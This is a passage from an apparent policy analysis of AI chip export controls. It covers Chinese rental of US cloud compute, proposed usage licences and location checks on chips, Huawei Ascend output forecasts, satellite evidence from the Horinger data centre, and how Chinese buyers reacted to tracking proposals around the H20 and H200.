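The total computing power that China rents is much less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold chips totalling about 20 million H100e from 2022 to 2025, of which about 9 million H100e is available for anyone to rent. That is an upper limit on Chinese renting, and the true amount must be far lower because customers elsewhere rent most of these chips. But even a tenth of that limit would be 900,000 H100e, equal to nearly half of Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power inside China.

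American law was slow to cover chip rentals. The diffusion rule would have restricted leasing to Chinese customers, but the government dropped it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but do not clearly cover renting the same chips to a Chinese company. The Act would give BIS clear authority over rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

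In August 2026, BIS was studying how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). By early November, Chinese AI companies expected tighter rules and were trying to secure overseas chip capacity, AsiaOne reported in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

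The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Morrison Foerster explains. The same condition applies to other countries under an American arms embargo. Overseas data centres that serve such companies must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

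The rule creates a legal duty, but it does not give BIS a way to stop a chip. That could matter in cases like Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies and that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. The listing could block future purchases but had no effect on the chips Megaspeed already had. With usage licences, a regulator could have suspended those chips during the investigation.

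In Petrie's design, however, a licence identifies a chip and not the person using it, so the regulator would have to rely on the data centre operator to report who its customers were. A Chinese company could rent through an intermediary, just as smugglers buy through one. But licences would give the regulator a stronger penalty for lying, since an operator caught hiding a customer could lose the use of its chips within weeks. Honest customers on the same chips would also lose service, which might make officials reluctant to use the penalty.

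### What licences cannot do

A chip sold before the scheme begins has no licence function unless its owner installs one. Petrie argues from Nvidia's public documentation that H100s probably have the security features needed to add licensing through a firmware update. BIS could make the update a condition of buying more chips, which would persuade a cloud company that buys every year to install it. A smuggler would keep the old firmware, so most of the chips already smuggled into China would stay outside the scheme.

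Physical possession is a bigger problem for licences than for location checks, because an unlicensed chip is useless to its owner, who therefore has a strong reason to try to unlock it. Petrie acknowledges that the firmware version is vulnerable to physical attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims for much stronger protection, enough to withstand a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. It treats a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as a harder case.

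O'Gara and colleagues similarly distinguish attackers who fear discovery from those who do not. A cloud company in Singapore has contracts and future purchases to lose, so evidence of tampering may be enough to deter it. A government that has already broken with the coalition does not have that fear. Licences are therefore more dependable against companies in friendly countries than against rival states.

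Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop permanently. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a licence. These precautions reduce the risk of theft or accident, but a foreign buyer's data centre would still depend on another government's permission.

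An independent producer therefore has little reason to adopt the coalition's licences, and can advertise that its chips work without them. It could build a licence function that its own government controls, but this would give the coalition no control over the chips. A licence that needed signatures from both sides might be more acceptable, but only if each side trusted the hardware.

### How leverage wears away

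The threat to withhold licences gives buyers a reason to look for chips that don't need them. The dispute over Nvidia's H20 offers some evidence of how Chinese buyers react to such worries, but the effect on leverage is easiest to see in a hypothetical example with numbers.

Suppose that an outsider holds 300,000 H100e of licensed imports and 200,000 H100e of domestic chips that need no licence. The share of its computing power that the coalition could remove is:

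leverage = licensed computing power ÷ (licensed + domestic computing power)

This share starts at 60 percent and falls quickly if the outsider buys no more licensed chips and its domestic stock doubles each year.

| Time | Licensed H100e | Domestic H100e | Share lost if licences lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300,000 | 200,000 | 60% |
| After 1 year | 300,000 | 400,000 | 43% |
| After 2 years | 300,000 | 800,000 | 27% |

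After two years, the outsider could lose every licensed chip, 27 percent of its total compute, and still have 800,000 H100e, more than the 500,000 it began with. The loss would still hurt, especially if its rivals had grown faster, but it would no longer be crippling.

Some of this decline would happen anyway as domestic producers expanded. If the domestic stock grew by only 50 percent a year without the threat, it would reach 450,000 H100e after two years, and the coalition's leverage would be 40 percent. The threat would then account for the drop from 40 to 27 percent.

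The coalition could keep its leverage at 60 percent by selling the outsider another 900,000 H100e of licensed chips, bringing the outsider's licensed total to 1.2 million after two years. Those sales would make the outsider far more powerful until the coalition withheld the licences. The outsider would also have to accept more dependence on a government that might switch its chips off. Its alternatives depend on how many chips its domestic producers can make. Few outsiders have such producers, though China has Huawei.

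## Huawei's Ascend chips: the largest supply outside the mechanisms

China's leading foundry, SMIC, makes the logic dies for most of Huawei's newest Ascend chips. Neither company has to follow the coalition's rules, so every Ascend counts here as outside the mechanisms.

### Coverage in 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, against 5.9 million accelerators from Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much wider. Rating each chip by its peak speed, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million. The newest Ascend, the 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

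If every Nvidia chip made in 2026 had a working mechanism and no Ascend did, coverage of the two companies' output would be:

by number = 5.9 million ÷ (5.9 million + 1.5 million) = 80%

by computing power = 23 million ÷ (23 million + 0.88 million) = 96%

This is a best case, since Nvidia's own monitoring service covered only a little over 100,000 GPUs in November.

Google, another maker in the coalition, designs accelerators called TPUs and buys them through the American chip company Broadcom. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100e, twice the second quarter's total. The two quarters together add roughly 1.3 million chips, or 3 million H100e, to the coalition's supply.

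China also has other producers. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, sold about 110,000 of its main accelerator in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which also cites a Bloomberg report that the company was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026. That accelerator is rated at 0.26 H100e, so 500,000 of them would add 130,000 H100e. This estimate may be a little low, because Cambricon's next model should be faster.

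| Makers counted, 2026 | With a mechanism | Without one | Coverage by number | Coverage by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Huawei | 5.9 million chips, 23 million H100e | 1.5 million chips, 0.88 million H100e | 80% | 96% |
| Plus two quarters of Google's TPUs | 7.2 million chips, 26 million H100e | 1.5 million chips, 0.88 million H100e | 83% | 97% |
| Plus Cambricon's target | 7.2 million chips, 26 million H100e | 2 million chips, 1 million H100e | 78% | 96% |

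Including the remaining chips would hardly change coverage by computing power. A full year of TPUs and the chips that AMD and Amazon design would raise it slightly. Accelerators designed in China by Alibaba, Baidu and Biren would lower it, but probably not by much, since Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI computing power at about 80 percent. That share implies around 1.1 million H100e for all Chinese makers together.

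The mechanisms don't cover older Ascends either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, so it will have sold about 1.6 million in three years. The coalition could not retrofit these chips without Huawei's help.

Almost all of this computing power stays in China. Huawei shelved its plans to sell Ascends around the world because Chinese demand exceeded its supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Because Huawei currently has no spare capacity, restrictions on Nvidia chips can still reduce the total computing power available to outsiders.

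### Why memory determines Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip output from its memory supply, which is scarcer in China than logic dies. It works out how much memory Huawei could get from each source, then divides by the amount each chip needs.

The largest source of HBM for 2026 is a stockpile. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before American controls on it took effect. The calculation runs as follows:

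1. At 16 gigabytes (GB) a stack, the stockpile held 208 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei, or about 166 million GB.
2. Huawei used about 122 million GB on the chips it made in late 2024 and 2025, including the memory it lost to faulty packaging. That left about 45 million GB.
3. An Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, needs 128 GB. If 80 percent of the packages work, the remaining memory is enough for 280,000 chips.

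Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because smuggled memory met part of Huawei's needs in 2025 and left more of the stockpile for 2026. The other chips in its estimate are two versions of the 950. The 950PR is meant for processing users' prompts and uses cheaper, slower memory, while the 950DT uses HBM. The last column of the table shows each count multiplied by the chip's rating, about 0.8 H100e for a 910C and 0.5 for a 950.

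| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 H100e |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 H100e |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 H100e |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 H100e |

Chips with foreign memory provide about 43 percent of the computing power that Huawei adds in 2026, compared with about 14 percent from chips with Chinese HBM.

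The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls them highly speculative. Its total for 2026 has better support, because the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei produces only 6 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

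Analysts disagree much more about the number of chips than about this broad comparison. For 2025, the investment firm Bernstein estimated 700,000 Ascends and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis about 805,000, but the US Commerce Department said 200,000. Epoch AI, which uses 800,000, suspects the department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, which would leave out every Ascend with a foreign logic die or memory.

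### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. Its main forecast assumes that after that, Huawei gets HBM only from two Chinese companies, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. It also assumes that CXMT's monthly HBM production rises from 30,000 wafers at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei receives about two-thirds to three-quarters of that memory. On these assumptions, Huawei makes the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

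Two further scenarios are more favorable to Huawei. In one, it smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The other assumes Chinese memory production grows very rapidly up to 2030. The table shows coverage under each forecast if every Nvidia chip had a mechanism. It assumes Nvidia's 2028 output is 100 million H100e, and the last row compares Huawei's 2030 output with that figure.

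| Scenario | Huawei's output | Share of Nvidia's output | Coverage by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory sources | 0.88 million H100e | 4% | 96% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million H100e | 1% | 99% |
| 2028, with heavy smuggling | About 11 million H100e | 11% | 90% |
| 2030, rapid growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million H100e | 12–18% | 85–89% |

In the main forecast, coverage rises from 96 to 99 percent while Huawei's annual output also grows slightly. This can happen because the rest of the industry is growing so fast. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. By comparison, Huawei's output grows by a factor of about 1.7 between 2025 and 2026.

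The 1 percent figure is probably closer to a lower limit than to a best guess. It excludes smuggled HBM and chips that need no HBM, like the 950PR, even though such chips make up half of Huawei's output in 2026. If Huawei made another 750,000 of them in 2028, each twice as fast as a 950, they would add about 750,000 H100e and bring its share to nearly 2 percent. Epoch AI sees no sign of this in Huawei's published plans, but says a severe memory shortage could change them. The plans are already changing, as Huawei presented a faster schedule in September (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

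Huawei's share also depends on the measure used. An H100e reflects only peak arithmetic speed, but some work depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's share in 2028 is 3.2 percent instead of 1 percent, even with only Chinese HBM.

Higher forecasts often start from the supply of logic dies instead of memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 of those wafers. That could provide enough logic dies for tens of millions of chips a year, but there would be no memory for most of them.

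Some reports also count dies instead of finished chips. In 2025, The Japan Times reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including those for about 600,000 910Cs. Each 910C contains two dies, so the 910Cs would use 1.2 million, leaving enough for at most 400,000 other chips. The plan was therefore for at most 1 million chips, compared with Epoch AI's 1.5 million.

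Even a large error in the chip count has a limited effect on Huawei's share of computing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire considers an aggressive case in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's computing power would still be only 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly.

### The Horinger data centre

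Production forecasts rely heavily on company plans and analysts' models. Satellite images provide a partly independent check. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cooling equipment shows which buildings probably contain AI chips, because modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones. The buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye excluded them. They found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling in the other two zones. They estimated from the type, size and number of cooling units that the four could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.

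Cottier and Bye then looked for signs of activity. In one image, water vapour seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured ghost images around them, which meant they were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be operating, and they expected the fourth to start by December.

They estimated which chips were at Horinger by comparing the opening dates with Huawei's estimated sales, allowing four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total (90 percent confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). The 910Cs would be about 11 percent of all those Huawei had sold.

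Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how quickly the site has grown:

| Date | Buildings operating | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 (estimate) | 4 | 104,000 H100e |
| February 2028 (projection) | 5 | 141,000 H100e |

The images are good evidence that Huawei has put a large number of AI chips into use, but weaker evidence of how many. Satellites can't see the chips inside the buildings, and the assumed chip models come from the same sales estimates that the study might otherwise help to confirm. Still, one would expect a site of about this size if Huawei had sold hundreds of thousands of 910Cs. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

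The study also shows that an outsider's chips can be visible without any on-chip mechanism. Ascends need more power and cooling than Nvidia's chips for the same amount of computing, which makes a large cluster easier to spot. Looking for power and cooling would work much less well for a few thousand chips spread among ordinary data centres, and it doesn't reveal what the chips are computing.

### What a small share can train

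Horinger has only about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But it is large enough for serious training runs. The number of operations in a run is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. For a cluster of 100,000 H100e, about the size that Horinger should reach this month, running at 40 percent utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

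100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 operations

Outside estimates put the training of Grok 4, a leading American model of mid-2025, at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. The Ascend cluster would need about five months to match that. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100e and could perform nearly 4 × 10^27 operations in a 100-day run, more than ten times as many as the Ascend cluster could in the same time. A single uncovered cluster could therefore repeat a frontier run from last year but could not match the largest runs possible now.

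Forty percent utilization may be too high for Ascends, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and the chips often sit idle while they wait for data. At 20 percent, the run would take 200 days. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

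More recent reports are more favorable to Chinese hardware. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would be about 80,000 H100e, and half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek would be unlikely to order so many if it had given up on Ascends, though it may want them mainly for running finished models.

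The DeepSeek plan also shows that a few companies can collect much of a small supply. Huawei's output, at 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power, would not allow anyone to train a large model if it were spread evenly among thousands of customers. But its 2026 output is equal to nearly nine clusters of 100,000 H100e, or five without the 950PRs, whose slow memory probably makes them a poor choice for training.

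Even 96 percent coverage would therefore not be enough to verify a limit on large training runs.

### Uncovered chips from the coalition's own factories

Much of the Ascend chips' computing power depended on parts from companies in countries that might join a coalition. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan and HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies could legally buy foreign HBM until the American export controls took effect.

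American rules already barred TSMC from making these dies for Huawei, so Huawei had another company place the orders. Epoch AI names that company as Sophgo and says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through it in 2024. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the total at about 3 million dies and blames TSMC for failing to make basic checks on its customer. Other published estimates include 2.9 million and "more than 2 million".

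RAND calculates that 3 million dies could provide as much computing power as 1 million H100s. At that rate, the lower count of 2 million dies would provide about 670,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That would have been enough for almost all the Ascends sold in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 710,000 H100e. The 670,000 figure is also close to Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled Nvidia chips.

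The TSMC case weakens the idea that a coalition could enforce on-chip mechanisms through its foundries, because a foundry that does not know its real customer may also be mistaken about what the chip is for. A rule based on the chip's design would be harder to evade, since the foundry receives the full layout and could check it for the required security circuits. The foundry could not check for a mechanism that consists only of firmware, because the designer adds that later.

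The United States has since tightened its rules for foundries. Under the Foundry Due Diligence rule of January 2025, a foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list. The company can overcome this presumption only in certain ways, which the November 2026 rule on remote access narrowed further. According to Morrison Foerster, the restrictions now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a subsidiary in another country, though it will help less if the true owner stays hidden.

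### What controls on inputs can and cannot do

The controls on memory and manufacturing equipment have probably done more to limit computing power outside the mechanisms than any on-chip mechanism could have. Without foreign HBM, Huawei had to give half of its 2026 chips slower memory. Without the most advanced chip-making machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors per unit of area as TSMC can in Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei also made the 950's logic dies much smaller than the 910C's, probably because large dies from SMIC would have too many defects.

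These controls limit the number and speed of Huawei's chips, but they don't put a governance mechanism on any of them. A coalition could offer Huawei memory in return for adding one. Huawei is short of memory, so it has a reason to consider the offer. But the extra memory would increase Huawei's output straight away, and the coalition would then have to trust a mechanism that Huawei had designed and SMIC had built. If the mechanism had a back door, the coalition would have helped Huawei make more chips without gaining control over them.

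Such an offer will also become less valuable as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia can get 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Huawei's slower chips will account for nearly as much of the gap in computing power as its memory shortage.

The coalition may have more influence over Huawei's next major step. Huawei plans to start stacking the logic dies in its Ascend chips in 2030, to fit in more transistors without better chip-making machines. This requires precise equipment for bonding the dies, and the leading suppliers include Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria. Export controls do not cover most of that equipment. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter, so Chinese companies may already have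 much of what they need by the time any new controls arrive.

Huawei also has little commercial reason to accept a foreign mechanism while it can sell every Ascend it makes in China.

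## The H20 dispute: how Chinese buyers and regulators responded to tracking

Opponents of compulsory tracking argue that it will push customers towards makers such as Huawei, and so could reduce the coverage it is meant to increase. Their main evidence is a dispute over the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed in 2023 to sell in China under American export limits. In July 2025, China's internet regulator alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American tracking proposals. By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed data-centre chips to China, although tracking is only one of several possible reasons.

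### The summons of July 2025

The H20 had 15 to 30 percent of an H100's performance but accounted for 80 percent of Nvidia's Chinese revenue, according to 德正 (2025) in Deutsche Welle's Chinese service. The Trump administration banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July. Nvidia then ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC because Chinese demand was strong, according to a Reuters story cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

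Meanwhile, several groups in Washington were proposing ways to track chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May. In June, CNAS (2025) recommended that designers add software that would let owners prove a chip was not in China. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks. None of these proposals had yet imposed any requirements on Nvidia.

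The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the CAC said that American lawmakers wanted "tracking and location" features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material. The CAC gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown functions.

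Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors allowing remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). It went further in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

As Transformer pointed out, a ping-based location check needs neither of those things. But the usage licences CNAS proposed in 2024 would let an outside party stop a chip from working, so a Chinese official could reasonably worry about future American chips even without evidence against the H20.

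Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from buying H20s. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that authorities had sent notices to a range of companies, with the strongest warnings against using the chips for government or national security work. According to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), Reuters revealed the same week that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The trackers were hidden in the shipments rather than built into the chips, but the news is unlikely to have reassured Chinese buyers.

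H20 sales never recovered. In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said they were only about $50 million in the latest quarter. She blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

### The H200 licences

The next chip to go on sale, the H200, is from the same Hopper generation as the H20 but is about six times as powerful, according to an estimate cited in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). President Trump agreed to allow H200 sales after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026.

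Tang and Tran describe the main conditions. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. Exporters had to identify the end users, including anyone who would use the chips remotely. Each chip had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which allowed the government to charge a 25 percent tariff. None of these conditions required a location check on the chip.

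Some researchers estimated that the policy would allow China to buy just under a million H200s. Beijing was more cautious, and in late January it cleared three of China's largest technology companies to buy them, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that by spring Nvidia had orders but had not shipped any chips. American regulators required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations.

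Beijing relaxed its position slightly over the summer. In July, The Information reported that officials had offered to let several companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be under 200,000, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running finished models. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* in Tom's Hardware.

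Most of the chips stopped in Hong Kong. About 600,000 H200s were waiting there in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the stockpile equaled about 600,000 H100e, roughly two-thirds of the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

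On 17 November, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter ending 25 October. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said in general terms that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

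### Why Nvidia lost ground in China

Bernstein estimated that Nvidia had 66 percent of China's market for AI GPUs in 2024 and that its share could fall to about 8 percent in the coming years. In spring 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the share at zero. The research firm TrendForce uses a broader measure that covers chips from all foreign suppliers, including AMD, in China's AI servers. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's June figures.

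| Source of chips in China's AI servers | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip suppliers | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |

Nvidia may still have a market in China. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. The cards' combined list price was more than $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's H200 sales to China in the previous quarter. However, Beijing could block the deliveries.

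The American export controls are an obvious cause of Nvidia's decline. They have kept its best chips out of China since 2022, and before the CAC said anything about tracking, they stopped H20 sales for about three months. They also made the chips Nvidia could legally sell there easier to replace. The H20, for example, did far less arithmetic per second than Huawei's 910C.

Beijing's policy of self-sufficiency is another cause. Tang and Tran cite reports that officials sometimes approved imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum amount of domestic hardware, under a "70:30" ratio. Officials also reportedly warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

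Routing chips through an American laboratory also caused delays, and the two governments' conflicting rules held up H200s at customs. Some customers who wanted Nvidia chips could not get them, whatever they thought about tracking.

One episode is not enough to separate these causes, because they overlapped and nobody can observe what Beijing would have done without the tracking proposals. The best evidence would come from a choice between two similar American chips, only one of which had a location check. The H200 is a rough comparison. Its licences did not require a location check, yet Beijing restricted it, which suggests that the self-sufficiency policy was enough to limit sales. But the suspicions of 2025 may have influenced officials in 2026.

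The CAC's statement shows that a tracking bill can give a foreign regulator grounds to object before the bill becomes law, but it's unclear from the statement whether tracking was the regulator's real concern or a convenient justification for a policy it already favoured.

Many Chinese buyers seem much less worried than their government. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars from China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Blackwell is one of the generations on which Nvidia's location software can verify a chip's identity. These prices show that the possibility of tracking has not destroyed demand, but they do not show that buyers would accept a check they could not avoid, because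 smugglers' customers could decline to install the software.

Huang now accepts that smuggling is happening. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

### Who expects buyers to leave

Nvidia has been the most prominent company to warn about losing customers. In 2025, Transformer described Nvidia as treating tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, because both could make overseas customers distrust its chips. The think tank CSIS also questioned whether the Chip Security Act would preserve global trust in American technology.

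Tang and Tran argue more generally that stricter customer checks and monitoring can make a government worry about foreign intelligence gathering, which gives it a reason to rely on computing power it controls. Each new condition might therefore shorten how long American companies keep their influence over China's AI industry. Usage licences could lose their leverage in a similar way, but here a government might start looking for alternatives before anyone had threatened to switch off a chip.

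The bill's supporters think the danger is exaggerated. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* calls the Chip Security Act a "measured approach". Transformer notes that Huawei's chips remain far behind American ones in quality and scale, so buyers who switched to avoid a location check would be much worse off.

Some opponents of the bill object only on other grounds. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking is impractical at scale, burdens honest companies and creates a new target for hackers. The hacking risk could still matter to foreign customers. A government might trust the United States not to misuse a list of its data centres but worry that someone else will steal it.

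Nvidia's behaviour has become harder to reconcile with its earlier warnings. Huang argued in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. In the same testimony, he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. Three days earlier, Nvidia had made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States.

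Nvidia presumably does not expect most of those providers to leave, but it was also under heavy political pressure. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the announcement came just before Huang faced questions from Congress, and that Nvidia promised a new chief compliance officer at the same time. Nvidia may have decided that losing some customers was better than losing permission to export. The providers' response will be better evidence than the H20 dispute, because they are private buyers facing an actual requirement.

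If a location check drives away a smuggler's customer in Shenzhen, the coalition has achieved its aim. The argument about lost customers therefore applies only to lawful buyers, such as a cloud company in Jakarta that would otherwise have bought chips with a working mechanism.

### Unwilling buyers and limited supply

Buyers who dislike tracking still need another chip supplier. In spring 2026, Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders it had already received. Tom's Hardware reported that even Huawei's target of 750,000 950PR chips would probably fall short of demand, and that the chip's price had risen by about 20 percent.

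Huawei cannot respond quickly to new orders. JP Morgan estimated that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. At that pace, a wafer started in December 2026 would become a usable chip around August 2027, if Huawei could also find enough memory.

The number of purchases that switch therefore has two separate limits:

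purchases that switch = the smaller of (purchases whose buyers want to switch) and (spare supply from independent producers)

In an invented example, foreign customers buy 1 million H100e a year from the coalition's makers, all with working mechanisms. An independent producer sells 250,000 H100e without mechanisms. Coverage is 1 million ÷ 1.25 million, or 80 percent. The coalition then makes a location check compulsory, and some customers want to switch to the independent producer. Each customer who switches buys the same amount of computing power as before.

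| Purchases whose buyers want to switch | Spare outside supply | Purchases that switch | New coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 H100e | None | None | 80% |
| 400,000 H100e | 50,000 H100e | 50,000 H100e | 76% |
| 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 72% |
| 400,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e | 400,000 H100e | 48% |

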